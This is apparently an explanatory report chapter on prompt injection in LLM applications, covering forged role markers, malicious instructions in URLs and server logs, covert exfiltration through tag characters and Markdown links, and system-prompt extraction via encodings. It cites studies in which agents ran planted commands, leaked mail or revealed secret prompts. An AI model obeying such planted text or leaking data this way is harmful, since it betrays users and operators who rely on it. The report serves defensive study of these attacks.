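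### An escaper built for browsers

Handlebars, a templating language that fills gaps in a fixed text with values such as a customer's name, has a similar escaper. It was built to produce web pages, but many web developers now also use it for prompts, and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, a toolkit for building applications on language models, supports this use. Handlebars escapes a value if the developer writes the gap with two braces on each side, and inserts it unchanged if there are three. Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, tested whether escaping also protects a prompt.

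Suppose a chat format marked a guest's message with `<guest>`, an invented marker, and somebody typed it into a form. The escaper replaces the opening bracket with `&lt;`, leaves the five letters alone and replaces the closing bracket with `&gt;`:

```
Typed      <guest>
Escaped    &lt;guest&gt;
```

A browser separates tags from text before it converts `&lt;` into a bracket, so a visitor sees `&lt;guest&gt;` as `<guest>` and the browser never treats it as a tag. A model has no such separate steps and receives all thirteen characters of `&lt;guest&gt;`. These no longer match the marker in the developer's template, but a model trained on many web pages may well connect `&lt;` with a bracket.

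The escaper would leave the markers `[guest]`, `Guest:` and `### Guest` unchanged, because it rewrites only characters that could alter a web page, such as ampersands, angle brackets and quotation marks. The `%%TURN%%` marker from the earlier tokenizer example would also pass through unchanged.

Rashidi first checked real markers from six formats without running any model, then put forged messages in each format into 16 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the model abandoned its task and printed a given code word. GPT-4o mini gave the clearest results:

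| Format | Characters in its markers | Markers unchanged | Success, unescaped | Success, escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Angle brackets | 0 of 3 | 56% | 12% |
| ChatML | Angle brackets | 0 of 2 | 15% | 10% |
| XML-style tags | Angle brackets | 0 of 4 | 94% | 75% |
| Llama 2 | Angle and square brackets | 2 of 6 | 33% | 0% |
| Speaker's name and colon | Colon | 2 of 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Markdown headings | Hash signs | 2 of 2 | 88% | 88% |
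| No markers | None | – | 88% | 90% |

Success fell only in the formats whose markers the escaper alters. The rows can't be compared with each other because the developer's part of the prompt also changed to match each format. With 16 scenarios per format, some of the differences may be noise, but the count of surviving markers is deterministic.

Results from the other three models are less informative about escaping. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini followed the injected instruction in more than 90 per cent of trials with or without escaping. They did so even when the instruction had no markers, so removing the markers couldn't help much. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never followed the instruction. Rashidi sent every prompt to a hosted service as a single user message, so the markers arrived as ordinary text. Escaping the angle-bracket formats would probably make a larger difference on a server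 that turns them into reserved tokens.

A developer could escape the role markers of the model in use, but an attacker could still indicate a speaker in any other way, including by writing that the next paragraph is from the user.

### Content cues and structure cues

Edelman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of evidence about who is speaking. Content cues are in the message itself. For example, a short request suggests a user, and a block of JSON suggests a tool result. Structure cues are in the text around the message, such as a role name at the start of a line. Reserved tokens are also structure cues, but a model that relies on structure may respond to text that imitates them too.

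The evidence for content cues comes from linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a model's internal values. Ye and colleagues trained probes to recognise the role of a piece of text. They placed the same web text inside each role's markers, so only the effect of the markers distinguished the roles. They then marked the user's side of real conversations as tool output. Across four open models, the probes still gave it a 76 to 88 per cent probability of being user text.

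This reading correlates with what the model does next. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, Ye and colleagues kept the command fixed and varied the words around it, including plain statements about who was speaking. The attack succeeded in 2 per cent of the cases where the command registered least strongly as user text and in 70 per cent of those where it registered most strongly. In another experiment, they forged text that imitated a model's own reasoning. When a second model reworded this text but kept the argument, attack success fell from 61 to 10 per cent. The argument itself mattered little, since absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones.

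Ye's team concludes that style outweighs the role markers. Edelman and colleagues found that this depends on the model. In their test, "Who Said What", they show a model a conversation, quote a few words from it and ask whether the message containing them was a tool result. The model has to answer yes or no, so tool calls and refusals don't complicate the result. One version of the test puts several real messages inside a single message, with no markers between them, so only the content can mislead the model. The other fills every message with random web text, which gives no clue to who is speaking, and adds fake markers. For each model, the researchers used the fake format that worked best.

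Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong about misleading content but failed on fake markers. GPT-5.4 was wrong more often about misleading content than about fake markers. The results depended on the exact wording of the question, so they don't support a firm ranking of models. But they suggest why an attack that combines both kinds of cue works on so many models, since a model that ignores one may still respond to the other.

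*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), a study of 14 open models, found that even a genuine role marker can have little effect on which instruction a model follows when instructions conflict. In tasks that involved choosing a tool or a place to write a file, the researchers sent the operator's policy first, either in the real system message or as user text with a label naming the operator. Every model, with reasoning on or off, followed the policy less often when it was in the system message than when it was in labelled user text, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The Qwen3 models mostly followed the later of two messages, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly followed the developer's.

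### Why training leaves one cue in place

A model can learn the wrong method because the right and wrong ones usually agree. In normal conversations, the user's messages sound like a user and also follow the user's marker. Edelman and colleagues make this precise with a small transformer that they constructed by hand. To find the start of a message, it computes a score at each role name:

*s* = *s*<sub>real</sub> + *η* *s*<sub>fake</sub>

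The first term measures whether a reserved marker comes just before the role name, and the second measures whether an imitation does. The setting *η* ranges from 0, where the model ignores imitations, to 1, where it treats them as real markers. If a conversation contains no imitations, *s*<sub>fake</sub> is zero and every value of *η* gives the same result, so training on such conversations gives the model no reason to prefer 0.

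The researchers then trained small two-layer models to see which method they would learn. The first stage used mostly unmarked conversations, plus some with ordinary-text markers, much as web text contains some transcripts. The second stage introduced reserved tokens. The models then resisted fake markers but relied on content, so they failed when it was misleading. A third stage taught them to ignore misleading content, but they then began to fail on the fake markers they had previously resisted. An attack that combined both cues still worked in most cases, because the models had switched to relying on structure without learning to distinguish a reserved token from a copy.

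Fine-tuning a full-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, gave a similar result. The table shows how often it answered the "Who Said What" question correctly, on injections that were not in its training data:

| Test | Before training | Trained against misleading content | Trained against fake markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conversation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fake markers in Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
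| Fake markers in other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each kind of training worked against its own kind of attack, including marker formats the model hadn't seen in training, but did little against the other kind. Edelman and colleagues trained against one cue at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how well training against both would work. They accept that future models may learn to resist these attacks, but they expect training that only adds more special cases to be brittle.

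### A detector that compares two roles

The software that builds a prompt already has the correct role of every message. If it also had the role that the model infers, it could detect role spoofing by flagging any tool result where the two roles differ.

Edelman and colleagues found that asking the model for the second role works only until the attacker expects the question. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B each gave the wrong source for all the injected passages, which exposed the attack. When the researchers added a sentence to the injection telling the model to attribute everything to a tool if asked, detection fell to 0 per cent on Gemma and 25 per cent on Qwen. Asking about every passage would also be expensive.

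They therefore trained linear probes to distinguish tool results from other messages. The training conversations had correct role markers around random tokens, so the probes couldn't learn anything from content. The detector scores each token in a tool result and raises an alarm if any token looks enough like user or assistant text. This prevents an attacker from hiding an injection by surrounding it with harmless text to lower the average score.

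The researchers set the alarm threshold at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In a test of 1,000 conversations per condition, the probes flagged every injection on both models, with or without the added sentence, and no clean conversation. On a wider set of attacks, each of which had worked at least once in eight tries, they caught more than 99 per cent of injections. They raised no false alarms on 2,156 clean runs and conversations, but the true rate could still be about 1 in 700, which would be a nuisance in a busy service.

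The method requires access to a model's internal values, so only whoever runs the model can use it. It also can't detect an injection that isn't written to sound like another speaker. The added sentence was meant to make the model itself answer wrongly, not to fool the probe, and the tests don't include an attacker who searches for wordings the probe misses.

The performance of an older kind of role probe depends heavily on its training and the attacks it is tested on. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted the probes from Ye's team to a broad set of injections. They measured the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt, which would be 50 per cent with guessing. It was 71 per cent on a Qwen model and 77 on a Gemma model, rising to 82 and 80 when they counted only successful attacks. Many of their attacks gave orders without forging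 a conversation, so a role probe had less to detect. On role spoofing itself, Edelman and colleagues found that their own probes did better than the best of more than 100 versions of the older kind.

### Differences from the fixed-bytes results

The high success rates on commercial models seem to contradict the fixed-bytes experiment, in which ordinary-text markers succeeded in only 11 to 40 per cent of harmful-call cases on three of the four open models, and in 75 per cent on Qwen3-8B. But the two teams' baselines, forged texts and models differed.

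The baselines explain little of the difference. Zhan and colleagues report success rates without a control in which the user makes the request. Their success rate with reserved tokens is a rough substitute, since it shows how often a model calls the tool at all. Dividing the success rate with ordinary-text markers by it gives 16 per cent for GLM-4.5, 31 for Seed-OSS-36B, 40 for Llama-3.1-8B and 89 for Qwen3-8B. Only Qwen3-8B falls within the range of 63 to 104 per cent that Edelman and colleagues found in AgentDojo.

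The forged text probably matters more. Edelman's team imitated a longer exchange that ended in a plausible request from the user, while the main attack in the fixed-bytes experiment was a short block with a forged system message. When Zhan and colleagues forged a user message instead, success with ordinary tokens on GLM-4.5 rose from 11 to 36 per cent. On Qwen3-8B, a block containing an acknowledgement of the tool's result followed by a forged user message succeeded in about 95 per cent of cases, with or without reserved tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same block succeeded in 45 per cent of cases with ordinary tokens and 100 per cent with reserved ones, so better wording doesn't remove the difference between the two kinds of token on every model.

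The rest may be due to the models, none of which appears in both sets of attacks. The Qwen family looks similar in both studies, since Qwen3-8B followed ordinary-text markers and Qwen3.5-27B misattributed every message that contained them. More capable models may also be better at inferring a conversation's structure from its text, including a structure an attacker has invented. Qwen3-8B needed its reasoning to do this, which fits the idea. But the larger Qwen3-32B followed ordinary-text markers slightly less often than Qwen3-8B, so size alone doesn't explain it.

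Edelman and colleagues state that forged markers in tool results reach the commercial models as ordinary tokens, but outsiders can't confirm this because they can't inspect a hosted service's tokenizer. Running the longer forged conversation on Llama-3.1-8B, with ordinary tokens and the real user's request as a control, would separate the effect of the text from that of the model. Until someone does this, the lower rates on some open models are weak evidence that another model is safe, and even the 40 per cent rate on Llama-3.1-8B is high.

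## Web addresses read by AI browsers and log readers

A forged conversation works because the model misjudges who wrote a piece of text. With web addresses, the application can make this mistake before the model receives the text. Some AI browsers have put text from a link into the prompt as the user's own request, so a model could have followed it even if it read every role marker correctly.

### The parts of a web address

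A web address, or URL, has five main parts, and different components use them. Here is a link to a café's menu:

`https://cafe.example/menu/lunch?note=meet%20at%20noon#desserts`

| Part | In the example | What uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `https` | The browser, to choose how to connect |
| Host | `cafe.example` | The browser, to find the server |
| Path | `/menu/lunch` | The server, to choose a page |
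| Query | `note=meet%20at%20noon` | The site's code, if it knows the parameter `note` |
| Fragment | `desserts` | The browser, to scroll to a section |

To fetch the page, the browser connects to the host and sends a request that begins:

`GET /menu/lunch?note=meet%20at%20noon HTTP/1.1`

Browsers leave the fragment out of the request. Scripts on the page can read it, and some sites use it to keep track of which view is open. The server does receive the query, but if the café's code isn't written to handle `note`, it usually ignores the parameter and returns the menu as normal.

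The `%20` stands for a space, which a URL can't contain. Percent-encoding writes a byte as a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits, and 20 is the ASCII code for a space. Characters with a special role in URLs also need encoding. For example, a hash sign inside the note has to become `%23`, or the browser would treat the rest of the note as the fragment. A program therefore has to split a URL into its parts before decoding them. It also has to decode each part only once. `%2520` becomes `%20` after one round and a space after two, so a filter that decodes once may approve a different text from the one used by an application that decodes twice.

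Ordinary letters in a URL don't need encoding, so `meet%20at%20noon` is readable to people and easy for a model. But a sender may encode any byte, and `%6e%6f%6f%6e` is a valid way to write "noon". Searching the raw URL for "noon" would miss the encoded word, though any standard decoder restores it.

### A malformed address in ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, has a single bar for web addresses and requests to its built-in agent. Other browsers have long had a similar bar that searches the web for text that isn't an address. In Atlas, such text could instead become an instruction to an agent working inside the user's logged-in accounts.

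Jordà (2025) demonstrated the problem for the security company NeuralTrust on 24 October 2025 in *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection*. The test string looked like a link but had a space between the two slashes after `https:`, and plain-language instructions followed the address. The space made the URL invalid, so Atlas treated the whole string as a request from the user. According to Jordà, such requests may receive fewer checks than text from a web page. In the demonstration, the agent opened NeuralTrust's own website. Jordà also describes hypothetical attacks that use a link to a fake login page or an instruction to delete files from Google Drive.

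The URL parser was right to reject the string, and a model should normally follow its user's request. The fault was in the rule that treated anything that wasn't an address as the user's own words. People often paste links without reading them, and may not even have chosen what they paste. Fortune (2025) reported that one user had shown that a button on a web page could place hidden text on the clipboard for use against Atlas.

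Jordà recommends that the browser refuse a malformed address instead of passing it to the agent, and that users choose explicitly between visiting a site and asking a question. Because the browser's code would enforce the refusal as a fixed rule, it would block this route regardless of what the model does. Other proposals include asking the user to confirm before the agent uses tools or acts on another site.

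NeuralTrust found the flaw and published it on the same day, and its timeline lists no report to OpenAI and no fix. SC Media's *ChatGPT Atlas address bar a new avenue for prompt injection, researchers say* notes that the browser had come out for macOS that same week. The day before Jordà's post, OpenAI answered Fortune's questions about prompt injection in Atlas by pointing to comments from its security chief, Dane Stuckey. He described one mode in which the agent works without the user's account credentials and another that requires the user to watch the agent on sensitive sites. The first would prevent the agent from deleting files in Google Drive, since it couldn't reach them, but neither mode corrects the rule in the address bar.

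### Requests in the query

Perplexity, a search company, designed its AI browser Comet to accept questions in links. Opening a link with a question in its query string started a conversation with that question. LayerX, a browser-security company, turned this feature into an attack called CometJacking, which The Hacker News (2025) reported that October. The link was a valid URL that other programs could pass along as an ordinary address, but Comet took part of the query string as an instruction. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik separately described the same weakness, and writes that Comet treated the click as if the user had typed the text.

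A second parameter, `collection`, gave the request access to more data. Perplexity normally keeps web page content separate from the assistant's memory, which holds personal details from earlier use. LayerX found that any `collection` value Perplexity didn't recognise made the assistant consult this memory instead of searching the web. As in Atlas, an invalid value triggered a more powerful fallback. Comet could also reach Gmail and calendars that the user had connected. In LayerX's tests, one link sent the user's emails to LayerX's server and another sent calendar invitations, both encoded in Base64 to get past Perplexity's checks.

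LayerX reported the attack to Perplexity on 27 August 2025. Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". That reply is hard to reconcile with a test in which one click sent a user's emails out of the account. LayerX's write-up mentions no fix. Perplexity could let a link fill in the question but leave the user to send it. Many users would send it unread, so a conversation that starts from a link should also have no access to memory or connected accounts until the user grants it.

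CometJacking was a demonstration, but companies do use query parameters to influence assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts written for this purpose, from 31 companies in fields including health, finance and law. The links were behind buttons with labels such as "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saved this, it would store the company's claim as the user's preference, which could affect later recommendations. Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok all accepted prompts in links.

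Every sender was a real business, including one that sold security products. Free tools to generate the buttons were available online. Microsoft counted attempts but does not say how many succeeded. It reports that results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier behaviours in Copilot.

Microsoft also published a search that its customers can use to find such links. The search parses the URL, takes the parameter called `prompt` or `q`, decodes it and looks for words such as "remember" and "trusted". The order of these steps is right, but the search would miss a prompt that uses different words or is in a parameter with another name.

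### Instructions after the hash sign

Simonovich (2025), in *HashJack*, instead put the instructions in the URL's fragment, the text after the hash sign. A server never receives the fragment, so it returned its normal page. When the user asked the browser's assistant a question, the browser gave the assistant the full URL as context, and the assistant followed the instructions in the fragment. An attacker could therefore use a link to any legitimate site without altering it.

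Simonovich, a researcher at the network-security company Cato Networks, tested three products in versions from the summer of 2025 and published the results that November:

| Product | Instructions affected answers | Links in the answers | Sent user data to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Comet | Yes | Opened directly | Yes |
| Microsoft's Copilot for Edge | Yes | Asked for confirmation first | Not observed |
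| Google's Gemini for Chrome | Yes | Often led to a Google search instead | Not observed |

All three assistants could show a false support number or a wrong dose of medicine while the user was on a trusted site. Only Comet, which could act without further input, also sent account details to an outside address in the background. Simonovich used demonstration sites and reports no real attacks. The same prompts failed on Atlas and Claude for Chrome, but the report doesn't explain why. Those browsers may have left the fragment out of the prompt, or their models may have read the text and not followed it. Only leaving the fragment out would still protect users after a change of model.

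The vendors disagreed about whether this was a vulnerability. Microsoft received the report on 20 August 2025, confirmed the issue in September and reported a fix on 27 October. It told Cato it had also addressed similar variants. Perplexity's bug-reporting service closed the case on 19 August as "Not Applicable" because it couldn't identify a security impact. It reopened the case after Simonovich sent more scenarios, and in October Perplexity acknowledged that it had mishandled the report and rated the flaw critical. The final fix followed on 18 November. Perplexity had given LayerX the same first answer in the same period, so the answer may reflect how it sorted reports more than any settled policy.

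Google's Chrome team reproduced the behaviour but rated it low severity and did not treat it as a vulnerability. A second Google team closed a separate report on 3 October as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", and the issue was unresolved when Simonovich published. Google recorded no reason beyond that label. It had earlier told FireTail that an attack using hidden text in calendar titles could only deceive a person. That reasoning would also fit this case, since Gemini for Chrome gave false answers but sent no data. However, Microsoft fixed the issue in Copilot for Edge, where the attack was limited in the same way.

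Simonovich and the network company F5 both say that firewalls and server logs can't detect the attack. If the link arrives by email, though, a program that scans email can read the whole URL, including the fragment. Microsoft's published search would still miss the link because it checks only query parameters in links to the assistants' own sites.

Simonovich doesn't describe how Microsoft's and Perplexity's fixes work. The most direct fix is for the browser to remove the fragment before adding the URL to a prompt. If the assistant needs to know which part of a page the user is reading, the browser can take the section's heading from the page instead. The heading is still untrusted text, but it comes from the site rather than from whoever made the link.

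### Request text in server logs

A web server adds a line to its log for each request. For the link to the café's menu, the line might be:

`203.0.113.7 - - [07/Oct/2026:11:30:00 +0000] "GET /menu/lunch?note=meet%20at%20noon HTTP/1.1" 200 5120`

A typical line in a web server's log gives the visitor's network address, the time, the request, a status code (200 means success) and the size of the reply. The visitor chooses the path and query in the requested web address. A typical server logs a request even if the page doesn't exist, so anyone who can reach the site can write text into its log. Many logs also include the User-Agent, a header that normally identifies the browser but that the sender can set to anything. The server stores all this text without interpreting it, but a model that summarises the log may follow instructions in it.

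*Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, a post by the security company LevelBlue, demonstrates an attack that places an instruction in a request path. The instruction told the model to replace the sender's network address with another and not to mention the change, and the model's summary gave the false address. An analyst who relied on the summary would investigate the wrong machine. The same method worked in the User-Agent header, in the user name of a failed remote login and in the account fields of a failed Windows login. Each example is a single answer from an unnamed model, so the post shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

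Windows had recorded 120 characters in each of the two account fields, although the documentation limited the user name to 20. LevelBlue asked Microsoft whether this was an oversight. Microsoft replied that the issue did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing.

wal.sh's *Tainted Data in LLM Pipelines* describes a real request of this kind, made on 4 June 2026 to a text-conversion tool on a personal website. Someone had added a parameter called `llm` containing a percent-encoded command to disregard earlier instructions and write a looping script. The tool ignored the parameter, but the server logged it. When an AI agent later searched the log, the text triggered a safety filter and the session ended in a refusal. Nothing followed the command, and the site's owner doesn't consider the request an attack. But the refusal stopped a legitimate task, so an intruder could use similar text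 to keep an assistant from reading evidence in a log.

Intruders can also leave text for a model in decoys, which are resources that defenders set up to attract intruders. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) notes that an intruder who suspects a decoy has a reason to choose file names worded as instructions to an automated analyst.

### How often planted log text works

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured this on GPT-4o mini, a model that is now old. They generated log entries for known kinds of attack and added text to one field that an attacker could control, such as the URL, the User-Agent or a user name. The model then had to classify each entry or summarise it. In the undefended version, the prompt simply listed the fields. In the defended one, tags marked them as untrusted data and the model's output had to fit a fixed template. The table shows how often the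 added text hid or played down the attack, with 120 malicious entries for each figure:

| Added text | Classification, undefended | Classification, defended | Summary, undefended | Summary, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to ignore instructions | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| False claim of authority | 68% | 33% | 49% | 24% |
| Imitation of the log's end and a verdict | 17% | 16% | 96% | 38% |
| Order with the label "base64:" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

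The most successful text imitated structure, as forged role markers do. It led the model to write summaries that left out the attack or described it as routine traffic. The summaries didn't contain an explicit "benign" label, so a monitor that searched for that label would have missed them. A filter that removed suspicious keywords reduced the rate on these summaries to 27 per cent, which was better than the fixed template did.

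The last row doesn't test real Base64, because the words after the label were in plain English, but it serves as a rough control. The model never left out the attack when it ignored the added text, so ordinary mistakes can't explain the 96 per cent.

A false summary misleads an analyst, whereas an agent with tools can damage the system itself. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, tested eight models as assistants that debug cloud services, using 32 attack texts in logs, error reports and similar records. Error messages often repeat the input that caused them, so a value from a URL can end up there. Most of the planted texts looked like repair notes from a company's own manual. The test software intercepted the agents' commands and did not run them:

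| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran it when told only to report | Any dangerous command, harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

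Llama 3.3 also often ran dangerous commands when given harmless logs, some of which described completed repairs. This makes it unsafe as a debugging agent even without an attacker. Devstral 2's stated justification for one planted command was that the logs documented the solution.

Noticing an attack did not always stop a model from running dangerous commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the planted text in 72 per cent of trials and never ran the planted command, but it ran some other dangerous command in 19 per cent. It ran no dangerous commands on harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed the planted text more often, in 80 per cent of trials, but it ran the planted command in 9 per cent and some other dangerous command in about 7 per cent.

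### Repairs for log readers

To keep the visitor's text away from the model, the owner of wal.sh suggests extracting only structured fields, such as network addresses and status codes. This is safe, but it can discard evidence, because many attacks are visible only in the request path.

Agents that run IT systems have the same difficulty with telemetry, the measurements and error reports that software produces as it runs. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined attacks that plant misleading text in this data by sending requests that cause errors. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that such requests led agents to compromise their own systems. Cleaning the telemetry according to its structure blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance.

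Developers can also limit what a log reader can do. Shah recommends giving a debugging agent only the tools it needs, requiring a person's approval for any change and checking each command against a policy. An agent that can only read logs can't change a user's permissions, however convincing the planted text is. Instructing the model to report without acting worked for seven of the eight models, but this still depends on the model following the instruction.

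OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read its own logs to solve problems, had a similar weakness. Eye Security found that it logged text from the headers of outside requests unchanged. The maintainers patched this before the company published its findings. In Eye Security's test, the agent recognised the planted text and raised an alert, so the company showed a risk that depended on circumstances, not a working takeover.

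Google gave different answers to two reports about logs. Shah found that Model Armor, Google's filter for prompts, missed all 32 attack texts when they were inside log entries, although it caught them on their own. Google replied that bypasses of its safety guardrails were out of scope "regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is".

Google's Gemini Cloud Assist answers questions about a customer's cloud services. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, an advisory from March 2025, describes how text in a User-Agent header could make the assistant show a phishing link when it summarised the logs. The user saw the planted text only after opening the details of the log entry. Google accepted Tenable's December 2024 report of the problem and paid a bounty. It also changed the summaries to show links as plain text with their full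 address, so the reader can see where a link leads. An attacker's text can still influence the summary.

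## Encoded data in outgoing links and messages

A model can send private data to an outsider by writing it into a string that the application forwards as an ordinary link, identifier or message. LayerX's attack on Comet sent out emails this way, encoded in Base64. A URL is convenient for this because the owner of the server it names can read the data in the server's log and decode it.

### Invisible text in a Copilot link

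Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, can search a user's email and documents. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes an attack on it that Johann Rehberger disclosed in August 2024. The user asked Copilot about an email or shared document that contained planted instructions. Following those instructions, Copilot searched the mailbox for another message without asking the user, then replied with a link for the user to click. In the demonstrations, the messages it found contained sales figures and login codes for Slack, a workplace chat service.

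The user saw a harmless-looking address. After its last visible character, Copilot had added the private data in invisible tag characters. If a link to the café's menu ended with "noon" in tag characters, the screen and the browser's request would differ like this:

```
On screen   https://cafe.example/menu/
Request     GET /menu/%F3%A0%81%AE%F3%A0%81%AF%F3%A0%81%AF%F3%A0%81%AE
```

A user who hovered over such a link might see that something was wrong with it, but could not read what it contained.

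In Graves' tests, models rarely acted on tag characters unless something in the prompt explained them. Rehberger's planted text explained the encoding with a worked example for Copilot to imitate. Low rates in tests without hints are therefore weak evidence of safety if an attacker can put the hint in the same email.

Rehberger first reported only that Copilot handled tag characters, and Microsoft closed that report within a day as low severity. Microsoft opened an internal case in February 2024, after he demonstrated the whole attack. This difference is consistent with how Microsoft treats security boundaries, since invisible characters alone don't give anyone access to another person's data, whereas the full attack sent a user's email to an outsider.

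Microsoft didn't explain its fix, even when Rehberger asked. His demonstrations had stopped working by early July, and Copilot no longer seemed to make links in its answers clickable. *Trust No AI* (2024) dates the fix to July and notes that Amazon repaired a similar weakness in its Q assistant by not rendering links. Removing the links would stop this leak in any encoding, including Base64, which would still have been available if Microsoft had removed only the tag characters.

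### A link filter and a renderer in EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found another way to get data out of Copilot, which they named EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, traces it partly to a disagreement about what counts as a link. Copilot wrote its answers in Markdown, a notation for formatting plain text, and a filter removed links to outside sites before the user saw them. Markdown allows more than one way to write a link:

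```
[menu](https://cafe.example/lunch)

[menu][1]
[1]: https://cafe.example/lunch
```

The renderer, the program that turns Markdown into a formatted page, made a working link from either form. The filter recognised the first form but not the second, which puts the address on a separate line. Because of this parser differential between two conventional programs, the model only had to write a link in the second form to get it past the filter.

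Images had the same gap, and a browser fetches an image without a click. The page's content security policy limited the domains from which the browser could load images, but it allowed a Microsoft service that would fetch any address given to it and so could relay the request to an outside server. The user only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the attacker's email.

*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) called this the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, the month before the disclosure. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports no evidence that anyone had used the attack against a customer.

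Adding the missing form to the filter would fix this case, but Ravia lists several other variants that also got through. A more reliable filter would take its list of links from the renderer, so that both programs use the same parse.

### A guard that searches outgoing text

Another defence is to search everything an agent sends for the private value itself. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested this on an agent that had to summarise a web page controlled by an attacker. The agent's prompt contained a made-up secret token and a rule to send it only to one trusted host. The agent's tools recorded its requests without sending them.

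GPT-4o, a model that is now old, ignored plainly worded instructions to leak the token in all 200 trials. When the page instead presented the token as a signature that the request needed, success depended on the wording and ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. The researchers then asked for the token in various encodings and tested two guards. One searched for the exact token. The other also removed separators and reversed the encodings that its authors had anticipated. The table gives the share of 20 trials per encoding in which the token got out:

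| Form of the token | No guard | Exact match | Match after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Reversed | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Hexadecimal | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Base64 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Hyphens between characters | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Spaces between characters | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| **All anticipated forms** | **56.7%** | **50.0%** | **0%** |
| Rot-13 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Caesar cipher, shift of 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
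| Base32 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **All held-out forms** | **33.3%** | **33.3%** | **33.3%** |

The exact match stopped only the plain token. The decoding guard stopped every anticipated form, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0 to 3.1 per cent for the leak rate, but it stopped none of the leaks in the held-out encodings, which it was not written to reverse. The leak rates of zero for the Caesar cipher and Base32 aren't successes for the guard, because the token didn't get out in those forms without a guard either. When asked directly, GPT-4o could write the Caesar cipher but not Base32. The 33.3 per cent leak rate for the held-out encodings is the average of one complete failure and two encodings that the model didn't use, so a different choice of three could have given any figure from 0 to 100 per cent.

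The test on anticipated encodings shows little because it uses the same list of encodings as the guard. A program that reverses Base64 correctly will find a token in Base64 every time, so a score of zero mainly shows that the code has no bugs. The confidence interval applies only to more trials with the same six encodings, and an attacker can use others. A Caesar cipher alone has 25 shifts, and an attacker can apply one encoding on top of another. A fairer test uses encodings chosen by somebody who hasn't seen the guard's list, though it still only samples the possibilities.

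The guard's task was also unusually easy because the token was a fixed string that the developer knew in advance and the guard could search for. The sales figures in Rehberger's demonstration, by contrast, were ordinary email text that a model could have paraphrased without any encoding. The experiment did not test an agent that splits the token across several requests.

Rahman and Kim also tried some of their pages on the ChatGPT product, which didn't reveal the token in any of 48 valid trials. They couldn't determine which part of the product was responsible.

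### System prompts in another format

A user can sometimes obtain private text by asking for it in a different format. Developers often tell a model to keep its system prompt secret, and many models refuse a direct request for it. At a security conference in August 2024, Michael Bargury presented Copilot's system prompt, which he had extracted as text in a simple letter cipher. Willison (2024), in *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot*, notes that the prompt included an instruction to refuse to discuss it.

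Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, measured this on seven models. They wrote system messages containing made-up keys or internal policies and kept 46 that the models did not reveal when asked directly. They then asked for each message in 13 formats, including ciphers, Base64, and two common formats for settings files, YAML and TOML. A judge model counted any partial or paraphrased disclosure as a leak.

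The researchers also had a reasoning model rewrite the system messages with stricter confidentiality rules. The rules prohibited revealing any part of the secret and took priority over any other request. The table shows the leak rates before and after this change:

| Model | YAML, before | YAML, after | Base64, before | Base64, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 63% | 9% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89% | 54% | 9% | 4% |
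| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85% | 35% | 4% | 0% |
| Phi-3.5 MoE | 77% | 50% | 17% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 66% | 24% | 21% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 50% | 29% | 26% | 0% |

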